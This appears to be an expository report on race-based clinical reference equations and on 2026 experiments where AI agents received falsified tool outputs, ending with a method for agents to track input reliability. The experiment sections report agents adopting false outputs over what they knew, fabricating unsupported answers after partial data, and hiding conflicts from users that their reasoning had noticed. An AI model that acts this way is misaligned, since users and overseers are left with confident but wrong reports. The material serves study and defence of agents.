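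Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, agree with several of these points. They reply that, in many studies, the race-neutral equations correspond more closely to symptoms, scans and deaths across ethnic groups. They also say that all reference equations, old and new, rest on an outdated idea of health.

The same difficulty affects how researchers report errors. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* gives a false positive rate of 15% for restriction with GLI Global, using the race-specific equations as the standard. The 15% measures disagreement between the two, because with GLI Global as the standard, the same patients would count as cases of disease that the race-specific equations had missed.

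### Who gains and who loses

A lower percent-predicted value helps a patient who wants treatment or compensation and hurts one who wants a job, an operation or cheap insurance. Bhakta and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical patients near the cutoffs. The middle column uses the older average equation, called "Other".

| Decision and cutoff | Black equation | Average equation | White equation |
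|---|---|---|---|
| Referral for a lung transplant, FVC below 40% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Breathing support for muscle weakness, FVC below 50% | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| Cheaper life insurance, FEV1 of 60% or more | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Lung cancer surgery without an extra exercise test, predicted FEV1 afterwards of 30% or more | 31% | 28% | 26% |

Switching from the equation for Black patients to the average one gets the first patient a referral, changes nothing for the second, raises the third patient's premium and gives the fourth another test before surgery.

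The national comparison estimated that Black veterans would receive about $1.1 billion more a year in disability payments, a rise of 17%, and White veterans about $0.5 billion less, a fall of 1%. Among people who work with dust or fumes, the firefighting standards would disqualify 754,000 more Black adults and 1.27 million fewer White adults. Most of them do not plan to become firefighters, so these figures describe eligibility, not lost jobs. Still, the change would bring back some of the exclusion that the 0.85 factor was meant to end in the cotton mills.

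Whether the exclusion is unfair depends on the unknown value of h. If a Black applicant's smaller lung volume is harmless, the new equation excludes that person from the job for no reason, but if it reflects damage, the old equation allowed someone with weakened lungs to work in smoke. Bhakta and colleagues found no data on whether lower volumes in Black workers go with greater risk on the job. They suggest that employers could hire people near the cutoff and monitor them more closely.

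Race-neutral results raise a similar problem in surgery. Bonner and colleagues (2023) found that surgeons who saw them were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients. This would spare some patients an operation their lungs could not support and deny others a chance of cure.

Changing the reference equation would have had a small average effect on people already waiting for a lung transplant. The American allocation score once used FVC for patients with restrictive disease. Recalculating the 2020 waiting list of 1,399 candidates with GLI Global moves Black and Asian candidates forward by 21 places on average, which shortens their expected wait by 4.3 days. Hispanic and White candidates move back by about 4 places and wait 1.1 days longer. Some individual changes were larger, with waits up to 4.6 weeks shorter or 2.5 weeks longer. The score introduced in 2023 no longer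 uses spirometry, but doctors still use percentages of predicted to decide when to refer a patient, so the choice of equation can delay a person's entry to the list. Boas and colleagues describe a study of 24,279 cystic fibrosis patients in which GLI Global generally raised the percentages of White patients and lowered those of Black patients, which could change who gets a referral and who can join a drug trial.

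Changing the reference has consequences even where race plays no part. *Comparison of different reference values for lung function* describes a Dutch study of a drug trial for lung scarring. The trial required a minimum percentage on a test of how well gas passes into the blood, and switching from an older European reference to the GLI one would have made several more patients eligible.

### Recalculating old results

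Old spirometry results are as easy to recalculate as old kidney results, because the measured liters are on file. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that Khazanchi, who led the evaluation of the kidney waiting-time correction, and three co-authors have called for a remedy for people whose disability ratings or workers' compensation were too low because of race-based equations. One ruling required workers claiming compensation for asbestos exposure to have their results adjusted for race, and it stood for seven years before it was overturned.

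A remedy is harder to design for spirometry than for kidney function. The transplant network had a cutoff and an agreed replacement formula, and it could credit patients with extra waiting time without paying anyone. A compensation scheme that recalculated every file with GLI Global would owe money to many Black claimants and would find that it had overpaid many White ones. It could pay the Black claimants without reclaiming money from the White claimants, but it would still have to choose a reference without knowing which is right.

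Some researchers want to rely less on reference values. Bhakta and colleagues discuss testing everyone between the ages of 20 and 25, when the lungs are near their largest, so that later results can be compared with the person's own. Wallbanks also favors a personal baseline. Such a baseline would make later disease easy to detect, but a person whose lungs grew poorly in childhood would start with a low baseline that looks normal. Most current patients have no such early test.

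Another option, FEV1Q, divides the FEV1 by a fixed volume for each sex, the level below which only 1% of patients with abnormal lungs fall. The calculation does not require age, height or race. In the studies that Bhakta and colleagues cite, FEV1Q predicted deaths and COPD flare-ups better than percentages of predicted values or z-scores. Doctors could base its cutoffs on patient outcomes, as they do for blood pressure, where trials showed at what level treatment helps. However, they cannot use FEV1Q to judge whether a result is unusual for a particular person, and researchers have tested it mainly in COPD and in populations with little diversity.

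## Experiments on AI agents given wrong tool outputs

A ventilator that sets oxygen automatically cannot check its oximeter's readings. An AI agent might do better, because it can compare a number with other information, run a second check or ask a person before acting. To test whether agents do this, several research groups in 2026 gave them wrong tool outputs and recorded their answers.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. As Xu describes in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the model proposes an action in each round, such as a web search, and the software checks it, runs it and stores the result for the next round. The model's only information about its task comes from its context, the text that holds the instructions, the user's request and the record of earlier rounds. The software copies tool outputs into this text, so a laboratory value, a search result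 and a calculator's answer all reach the model as words and digits, usually with no information about how reliable they are.

### False outputs from three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models three tools. For each tool, they took a correct output and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search. They chose their own queries and received up to five real results, in which another model had rewritten the relevant passages to give a wrong answer. In some runs the wrong answer was plausible, meaning a real value that someone could confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In others it was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor, or an invented name.

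A sub-agent is another language model that does part of an agent's work. In this experiment, it returned five-sentence summaries of 45 scientific papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. One altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

The code executor ran programs that the agents wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. It ran them correctly, but a script then altered every number in the output before the agent saw it:

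altered number = ± correct number × r, or ± correct number ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

For plausible errors, p ranged from 1 to 100 and was below 10 in about half of the draws. Half of the problems also got the wrong sign.

Yang and colleagues measure the adoption rate, which is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent's final answer contains the false content. A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, because people give a model a search engine to supply what it does not know. They therefore also report the override rate, which is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages over the 14 models for plausible errors.

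| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

After a misleading search, models gave the false answer to more than half of the questions they could answer unaided. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of the plausible search errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano adopted 83.4%. With the code executor, rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without help, but gave the altered number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

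Two features of the tests probably raised these figures. Every search result that addressed the question, including those from further searches, gave the same false answer, so an agent could check it only against its own memory. The instructions for the arithmetic problems also told the agent to use the tool.

The override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for facts that change quickly, so the result is little explained by models sensibly trusting a search over their memory when the answer may have changed. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

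Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 search questions, the adoption rate was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33% and 40%. Each model ran only once per question, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, could be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading tool outputs with the same agents given no evidence about the task. Agents that benefited from correct outputs could do worse with persistently misleading outputs than with no evidence.

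### Which errors the agents accepted

Agents were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looked plausible. In the search test, they adopted 12.6% of the answers taken from unrelated questions and 36.9% of the invented ones. An answer from an unrelated question could be the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for a question about a chancellor, whereas an invented name fits a question that asks for a name.

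The arithmetic problems show the same pattern. The override rate was 50.9% when the altered number kept its correct sign and 15.5% when the sign was wrong. Agents adopted 24.5% of errors larger than 100% and 35.5% of smaller ones. They adopted 13.0% of errors in addition problems and 57.1% in logarithms, which are much harder to check without a calculator.

An oximeter reading that is 1.5 percentage points too high has the right sign and unit and a plausible size, and neither the agent nor the patient can check it by mental arithmetic. If the pattern holds, agents would probably accept such a reading almost every time.

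The source of a number can also affect whether a model adopts it. Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same altered results as a statement from the user instead of a tool output. The adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8% in arithmetic but hardly changed in web search and document summaries. The comparison is imperfect because the models that got the number from the user had no tool to call. Still, a developer who tests a model by pasting wrong numbers into a chat could conclude that it checks its inputs, although it often does not when working as an agent.

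In a task closer to real delegated work, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's reading report. When one decisive sentence of the report was false, they chose the answer it supported 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate probably overstates how much knowledge the models gave up, because they had answered only 40% of the questions correctly without the report, and guessing among four options would give at least two correct answers in three attempts on 16% of questions.

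### A wrong fact and a wrong calculation

The experiment that most resembled a chain of decisions used two tools in a row. Six models each had 54 problems in which they looked up a literary fact, used it to find a value in a table, and then did a calculation with that value in a code executor. The lookup tool returned a false fact that always led to another real entry in the table, so nothing in the next step looked wrong. The code executor then returned an altered result too.

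| Tools | Accuracy, both outputs correct | Accuracy, both outputs wrong | Adoption of the wrong fact | Adoption of the wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent and code executor | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% |
| Search and code executor | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% |

To get the right answer, an agent had to reject both errors. If the two rejections were independent, accuracy would be 0.509 × 0.450, or 23%, with the sub-agent and 0.374 × 0.473, or 18%, with web search. The measured accuracies are only slightly higher. The comparison is rough because the measured accuracies include runs in which the agent did not receive both false outputs. GPT-OSS-20B received both in only 10 or 11 of its 54 runs.

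These results show that errors from two tools add up, but not that one error makes an agent more likely to accept the next. Testing that would have required runs with only one wrong output, but the researchers ran only cases where both outputs were correct or both were wrong. The two errors were also unrelated, whereas reusing one biased reading produces related errors.

### Doubts that did not reach the user

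Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see whether the models detected a problem. Yang and colleagues examined runs where an agent adopted a false output, and used another model to search the last piece of reasoning for any statement that the output was wrong, suspicious or conflicted with something else.

With the code executor, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode wrote such a statement in 312 of 355 runs (87.9%). In 259 of the 355 (73.0%), the reasoning contained the correct value, but the answer gave the altered one. None of the 355 answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of its adopting runs and the correct value in 64.2%, and it warned the user in 12 of 173. In web search, the two models mentioned a conflict less often, in 49.9% and 59.3% of adopting runs, and warned the user in one of 1,401 answers.

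These figures have limits. The conflict label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and many runs had no summary, so the lower figures for their models may reflect missing text. The prompts asked for a short final line in a fixed format. A model could have written a warning above that line, but the prompts did not ask for one.

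Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content in search or arithmetic included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers that adopted false content. Without that model, the share was 1.5%. Someone who reads only the final answer, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a blood test, would therefore almost never learn that the agent had noticed a problem.

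### Remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy on some of the same models. The simplest was an extra instruction in the prompt. In separate versions, they told the agent to compare the tool output with what it already knew, to run one different check when the two conflicted, or to describe any conflict to the user. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, averaged over six models.

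| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing reduced adoption of false outputs most for search and summaries, but it also made the agents reject correct outputs. With correct search results, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, mostly because Qwen3-30B dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify barely lowered accuracy, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. It might work better in practice than in this test, where a follow-up search returned the same false answer. Its effect varied by model. For GPT-5.4 nano, it cut adoption in arithmetic from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not lower it in search. The instruction to disclose hardly changed adoption, but adoption is a poor measure of that instruction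 because an agent could adopt a false value and still tell the user about the conflict.

**Source details and reliability labels** had small effects. The researchers attached a source name (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) to each search result and told the agents to consider it. The adoption rate fell from 75.4% to between 71.1% and 72.4%, with little difference between a news agency and a social network. The rate was 70.3% for results labelled "low" reliability and 74.9% for those labelled "high". Numerical scores worked no better, with adoption rates of 71.5% for results marked 0.10 for reliability and 73.7% for those marked 0.95. Without an instruction to consider the labels, none had a reliable effect.

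The labels may be more effective than they look here, because all the results in a search carried the same label and an agent that distrusted them had no better source. But a patient with one oximeter is in the same position, and a label of "low" does not show the likely direction or size of the reading's error.

**Further training** helped little. The researchers trained three models on web search examples, using four methods. Training on successful answers made GPT-OSS-20B worse: its rate of adopting false content rose by 12.1 points, and its accuracy with correct results fell by 11.0 points. Training that rewarded resisting a false result over adopting it lowered the adoption rate in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.8 points, most of which could be chance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, lowered the rate by 2.5 points in one model and raised it slightly in the other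 two. In a separate attempt, Gemma-4-12B learned from a teacher model's signals on correct and altered results. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly. The training runs were small, with 194 to 904 examples for the four main methods, so larger ones might do better.

**Activation steering** changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the code executor had returned a result. The classifier could almost perfectly tell correct results from altered ones, even though the model had accepted both. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activity between the two cases and added some of it during later runs to push the model toward its state after a wrong result. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B's adoption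 rate fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with altered results rose from 23% to 29%. At four times that strength, its accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer errors but did not answer more problems correctly, because more of its runs ended without an answer.

The classifier's success shows that these models have information about the error that they do not use. They probably have it because they can roughly do the arithmetic themselves. An agent that reads an oximeter has no comparable information unless something else in its context, such as fast breathing, conflicts with the reading. Steering is therefore unlikely to help with a biased sensor.

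### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Tools also fail openly, with an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared open failures with wrong outputs that came without an error, in 1,920 trials with six models on simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong once. The call timed out, the tool was no longer available, a parameter had been renamed, or the call succeeded but returned a wrong value. The wrong values were numbers changed by 20% to 60%, lists missing an item, or altered fields.

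| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A sound value | 26.8% |

The last row matters as much as the others. If one tool output in 20 were wrong without any error message, then among 1,000 outputs the agents would object to 29 of the 50 wrong ones and 255 of the 950 correct ones. About nine in ten objections would be false alarms, and a person who received them all would soon stop reading them.

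Kraishan also found that an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected did not help. It changed the share of problems noticed by 0.6 percentage points in one Claude model and 2.5 in another, both within chance, and Kraishan tried it on only those two models. The verification instruction had a modest benefit, perhaps because it asked for a second, different check and not just a brief look.

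Agents given a wrong value ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But the comparison covers only changes to the simulated system, such as files or bookings, so an agent that told the user a wrong number could still count as matching.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents tell the user after a fault. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. In 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6% of the final answers were correct, 37.1% admitted failure or gave no result, and 17.3% stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The share stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B.

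Partial data was the most harmful fault, leading to a fabricated answer in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system refused permission to read a file, the agent honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. To check that the content of the tool's output caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned.

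| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents that repeated a failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabrication mainly to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data when it first sees it and builds on it. When a fault damaged the data without blocking the call, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

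A monitor reduced the problem by combining a stronger model, which watched for mistakes after an error, with code that checked whether the numbers in the final answer appeared in any tool output or followed from them. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. After partial data, however, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The sum of half a table follows correctly from the rows the agent received, so it passed the code's check. A biased reading would also pass, because the number in the answer matches the number from the tool. An instruction never to fabricate values also helped overall, but not with partial data.

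The studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that models with a reasoning phase noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without one. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The Qwen models in the study by Yang and colleagues also adopted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned first. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent wrote about it in its next message, so a model that expressed doubts only in its reasoning would count as noticing nothing.

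### A tool that is less accurate for some cases

In all of these tests the researchers planted the errors. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, instead used a tool that made its own mistakes, more often on some cases than on others. The tool was a graph neural network, trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, and the task was to sort papers into 40 subjects. The network works best for papers whose citations mostly link them to others on the same subject.

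| Neighbours on the same subject | Tool's accuracy | Agent's accuracy with the tool | Agent gave the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 99.2% |

The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, copied the tool's answer as often where the tool was wrong 70% of the time as where it was wrong 29% of the time. The tool could also return an anomaly score that flags papers it is likely to get wrong. In 83% of cases the agent made a single call, read the label and did not check the score.

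Copying the tool's answer was reasonable on average, because the agent was right only 16% to 42% of the time without any tool, and its instructions told it to consult its tools. But when a paper's neighbours were mostly on one subject, simply checking their subjects gave the right answer 81% of the time, and the agent still copied the tool, which was right 71% of the time.

The larger models relied on the tool more. Agreement rose from about 60% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% in one with 7 billion, partly because the smaller model often failed to use the tool properly. These are small, older models, and the trend may not continue in larger ones, since in tests by Yang and colleagues larger models generally adopted fewer errors than smaller ones.

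Wang and Vemuri then tried a rule that switched from the tool to the neighbours' subjects when those mostly agreed. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for the papers that suited the rule but fell from 29% to 18% for papers with few neighbours on the same subject, and overall accuracy did not improve. Using the signals available to the rule, such as the tool's stated confidence, could have achieved at most about a third of the possible improvement. A prediction model has similar difficulty with bias that differs between groups when none of its inputs distinguishes the groups.

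### Clinical tests and the errors they leave out

The closest medical test is by Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minnesota. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, agents looked up results and placed orders in simulated patient records. The tools sometimes returned an outdated measurement, another patient's data or a conflicting provisional value, or reported a timeout that left it unclear whether an order had gone through. On tasks that the agents could do when the tools worked correctly, they failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault, depending on the model.

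MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and the record, raised the success rate on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. It rereads the original record, confirms that the data belong to the right patient, and gives final results priority over provisional ones. But with Llama-3.1-8B, the number of runs that left a forbidden change in the record rose from 125 to 174, out of 202 runs in which the task required an action.

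All of these checks assume that the original record is right. A reading from a biased oximeter belongs to the right patient, is up to date and has final status, so MedGuard would pass it. Work on medical calculators makes a similar assumption. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) divides its system's mistakes into 80 wrong values taken from the notes by the model and 66 errors in the calculating program. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) covers calculators that feed other calculators, and its system compares each input with the clinical text before running them. Neither approach would catch an eGFR that an agent copied correctly from the notes but that had been calculated with a poor equation.

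Searches of preprints found no test that gave an agent biased oximeter readings, kidney estimates or calculator inputs. The searches did not cover medical journals, where such a test may exist. The errors in these experiments are mostly single falsehoods, whereas a sensor's bias is small, steady and different for different groups, so such a test would need a different kind of error.

The most obvious difference between these experimental errors and measurement bias is size. If Kraishan's method altered a saturation of 92%, the agent would see a number above 110 or below 74, and most readers would notice the error. A bias of 1.5 points would change the same reading by 1.6%. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, only about one in ten plausible errors was that small.

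In that test, the script altered numbers by the same factor each time an agent ran code for a given problem. An agent could therefore have found the factor by printing a number it knew, such as 1, and checking the output. An arterial blood sample can likewise reveal an oximeter's error, but an agent cannot take one. Across the problems, the errors were upward and downward equally often, whereas an oximeter that reads high on dark skin errs upward for patient after patient.

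None of the tests planted errors that varied by group, as an oximeter's errors vary by skin tone. In an analysis in *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026), oximeters read 90% or more while true saturation was below 90% in 6.6% of observations from people with light skin, 6.2% from those with medium skin and 18.9% from those with dark skin. An agent could pass every test described here and still give false reassurance about three times as often to people with dark skin as to the others.

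Adoption and override rates would not detect this. An agent that reports the reading it received has done nothing wrong, and the override rate can only be measured on questions that a model can answer without the tool, which rules out a patient's blood oxygen. A better test would copy the design that Martins and colleagues used for prediction models. Researchers could run the same agent twice on the same patients, once with SpO2 and once with SaO2, and compare how many patients with low oxygen it misses in each skin-tone group.

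The tests also lag behind the models in use. The strongest models Yang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and they tested these only on web search. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade answers, not as an agent. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Those models would probably catch more of the wrong sums and false search results, but they have no more access to a patient's arterial blood than the older models.

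## How an AI agent can model and report the reliability of its inputs

An agent cannot take an arterial sample, but it can track how each number was produced and allow for the likely error when deciding what to do. Researchers have tested parts of the five-step method below, mostly on benchmark questions and stored records.

A hypothetical 50-year-old Black man with dark skin and advanced kidney disease is at home with a chest infection. An agent that prepares notes for his clinic receives three results. His home oximeter shows 95%, just above the alarm level of 94%. A laboratory that still uses the 2009 equation reports an eGFR of 20.8, just above the transplant limit of 20. A lung test from last month puts his FEV1 at 83% of predicted, above the traditional limit of 80%. All three results look acceptable, but each may make him seem healthier than he is. The oximeter's error rates are also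 hypothetical unless the text names a study.

### Step 1: Keep a reliability record

A reliability record is information attached to a value that shows how somebody measured it, how wrong it tends to be, and for whom.

| Field | Oxygen saturation, 95% | eGFR, 20.8 | FEV1, 83% of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or equation | Fingertip oximeter, model number | 2009 CKD-EPI with race coefficient | 2012 GLI equation for African Americans |
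| Test population | Ventilated adults | 8,254 people in ten studies | 3,545 healthy African Americans |
| Error by group | Misses 7% of low-oxygen cases in lighter skin, 30% in darker skin | About 5 points too high for Black patients near the limit | Unknown |
| Raw inputs | None kept | Creatinine 3.7, age 50, male | 2.5 liters, age, sex, height |
| Time | This morning | Last month | Last month |

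Health data standards can already record much of this information. Hospitals commonly exchange results in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which has fields for a measurement's device, method, body site, time and reference range, and for links to the values behind a calculated result. Codes from LOINC, a catalogue of tests, can distinguish an oxygen saturation measured by a pulse oximeter from one measured in blood, and one eGFR equation from another. However, most of the FHIR fields are optional, and there is no standard field for error by group, so a hospital would have to add one as an extension.

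Tool interfaces for agents carry less information about reliability. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, defines three optional notes on content: its intended audience, its priority and the date of its last change. Only the date helps an agent judge reliability. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists five open proposals for new labels, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. The release notes for the July version, also from Model Context Protocol (2026), highlight scaling, long-running tasks and authorization. A trust label for a whole tool would not be enough, because the same oximeter can be accurate for one patient and not for the next. Until the standards can describe the reliability of individual readings, a tool can return the record as data beside the value.

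An agent should treat an empty error field as unknown, never as zero error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) applies the same principle to tools that time out. Its checker returns true, false or unknown, and the software repeats an action only when the checker confirms that the first attempt failed. For an oximeter, the record could also include conditions on the day of the reading. The FDA lists skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish among the factors that can affect a reading.

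*When Derived Measurements Mislead* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a model uses such a record. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, a heart rhythm that software had derived from a light sensor of the kind found in oximeters. In 300 recordings, the software found a regular rhythm while an electrocardiogram, which the model never saw, showed an irregular one. The model accepted the wrong rhythm all 300 times. When it also received a label of high or low reliability for that recording, with a probability and a short explanation, it corrected 45% of its errors. With a label taken from another patient's recording, it corrected 19%, so much of the benefit came from information about the specific case.

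More than half of the errors remained, some of them probably because the program that produced the labels also makes mistakes. Still, these labels for individual readings had a larger effect than the general source labels tested by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that a record should describe the individual reading where possible. The reading-level labels also caused few needless checks, leading the model to ask for verification of 3.6% of the reliable readings it had at first accepted.

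### Step 2: Infer the true value

A reading is evidence about the true value, and its strength depends on how often the device would give the same reading to someone who is ill and to someone who is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient has low oxygen despite a reading above the alarm level is:

chance of low oxygen = (L × m) ÷ (L × m + (1 − L) × r)

Here L is the share of patients with low oxygen, m is the device's miss rate, and r is the share of the other patients who read above the alarm level. In the EXAKT study by Martin and colleagues, 16% of blood samples showed saturation of 92% or below. Suppose that L is 16% and r is 90%. If m is 7%, the chance that a patient who reads above the alarm level has low oxygen is 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.756), or 1.5%. If m is 30%, the chance is 6%.

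So the same reassuring reading leaves one patient with four times the risk of another. The 16% comes from patients on ventilators, and people at home have low oxygen less often. With L at 5%, the two chances fall to 0.4% and 1.7%, still about a fourfold difference.

This calculation uses only the fact that the reading was above the alarm level, but the agent also knows that it was 95, the lowest reading that counts as reassuring. Most patients whose low oxygen is missed will have readings close to the limit, while most healthy patients will have higher ones. The table gives one plausible spread of readings, with the simplifying assumption that patients without low oxygen get the same readings on both devices.

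| Reading | Low-oxygen patients with this reading, 30% missed | Low-oxygen patients with this reading, 7% missed | Other patients with this reading | Chance of low oxygen, 30% missed | Chance of low oxygen, 7% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 12% | 4% | 6% | 28% | 11% |
| 97 | 5% | 1% | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 99 | 2% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

If the device misses 30% of cases, a reading of 95 raises the chance of low oxygen from 16% to 28%, even though that reading looks normal.

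Evidence that doesn't depend on the oximeter enters the calculation through L. Suppose the patient is taking 30 breaths a minute, and 40% of patients who breathe that fast with a chest infection have low oxygen. The same reading of 95 then leaves a 57% chance of low oxygen. An agent that used the breathing rate only to comment that the patient "seems breathless" would lose most of the information the rate provides.

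The other two results need different treatment. For the kidney value, the agent can recalculate from the creatinine, which gives 19.1 by the 2021 equation. For the lung result, nobody knows the size of the error, so the agent can only list the possibilities. Suppose the three equations predict 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 liters for this man, as they did on average for Black participants in the national survey. His 2.5 liters are then 83% of predicted by the Black equation, 78% by the average one and 71% by the White one.

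### Step 3: See whether the decision changes

The agent now repeats each decision with every value in the plausible range. Suppose the clinic orders an arterial blood test when the chance of low oxygen is above 3.3%, a limit that follows from the costs in step 4. At a reading of 95 the chance is 11% or 28%, depending on the miss rate, so the patient needs the test either way. At 99 he does not need it at either rate. The decision depends on how well the device works on his skin only at readings in between, such as 97.

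He qualifies for the kidney waiting list with the current equation's estimate of 19.1, but not with the laboratory's 20.8. The 2009 equation without the race coefficient gives 18.0, which also qualifies him. His true filtration rate is uncertain by several points, but this doesn't affect whether he can join, because the waiting-list rule uses the estimate. The uncertainty does matter for drug doses, which depend on how fast his kidneys actually clear the drug.

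His lung result has fallen 11% from the 2.8 liters he blew out two years ago, whichever equation the laboratory uses. That is more than twice the yearly loss among patients with normal lungs at Massachusetts General Hospital, and reason enough for further tests. But the clinic also has to state on a disability form whether his FEV1 is below 80% of predicted, and that answer depends on the equation.

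Before counting agreement between results as confirmation, the agent should check whether they share a source. Suppose a patient's home oximeter reading is reassuring, and the clinic's software, using the same oximeter, also rates the patient as low-risk. If the two results were independent, and each missed 30% of low-oxygen cases and was reassuring for 90% of other patients, the second result would lower the chance of low oxygen from 6% to 2%, and the agent would skip the blood test. Because both come from the same oximeter, the chance stays at 6% and the patient needs the test. The agent can check for this by tracing the raw inputs in each record back to the instrument and counting values from the same instrument only once.

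A second AI model is not fully independent either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models from six companies on the same 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. The models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, where 0 would mean no relation. Revising how the answers were marked reduced this to 0.21. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training can agree because they make the same mistake.

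Separate instruments can also err in the same direction for a particular patient. This man's oximeter, kidney equation and lung equation each tend to make a Black patient with dark skin look healthier than he is. Three acceptable results are therefore less reassuring for him than for a White patient.

### Step 4: Act, remeasure or hand over

An agent can accept the value and go on, ask for a better measurement, or pass the case to a person. The choice depends on what each costs if the patient does and does not have low oxygen. The clinic should set these costs, since they express how much harm it is willing to risk. Suppose a blood test, including the trip, costs 1 unit and missing a case of low oxygen costs 40. A blood test also delays treatment, which costs 10 if the patient turns out to have low oxygen. An immediate call to a doctor costs 5 and avoids the delay. If p is the chance of low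 oxygen, the expected costs are:

accept the reading = 40 × p

order a blood test = 1 + 10 × p

call a doctor now = 5

| Chance of low oxygen | Accept | Blood test | Doctor now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5 | Accept |
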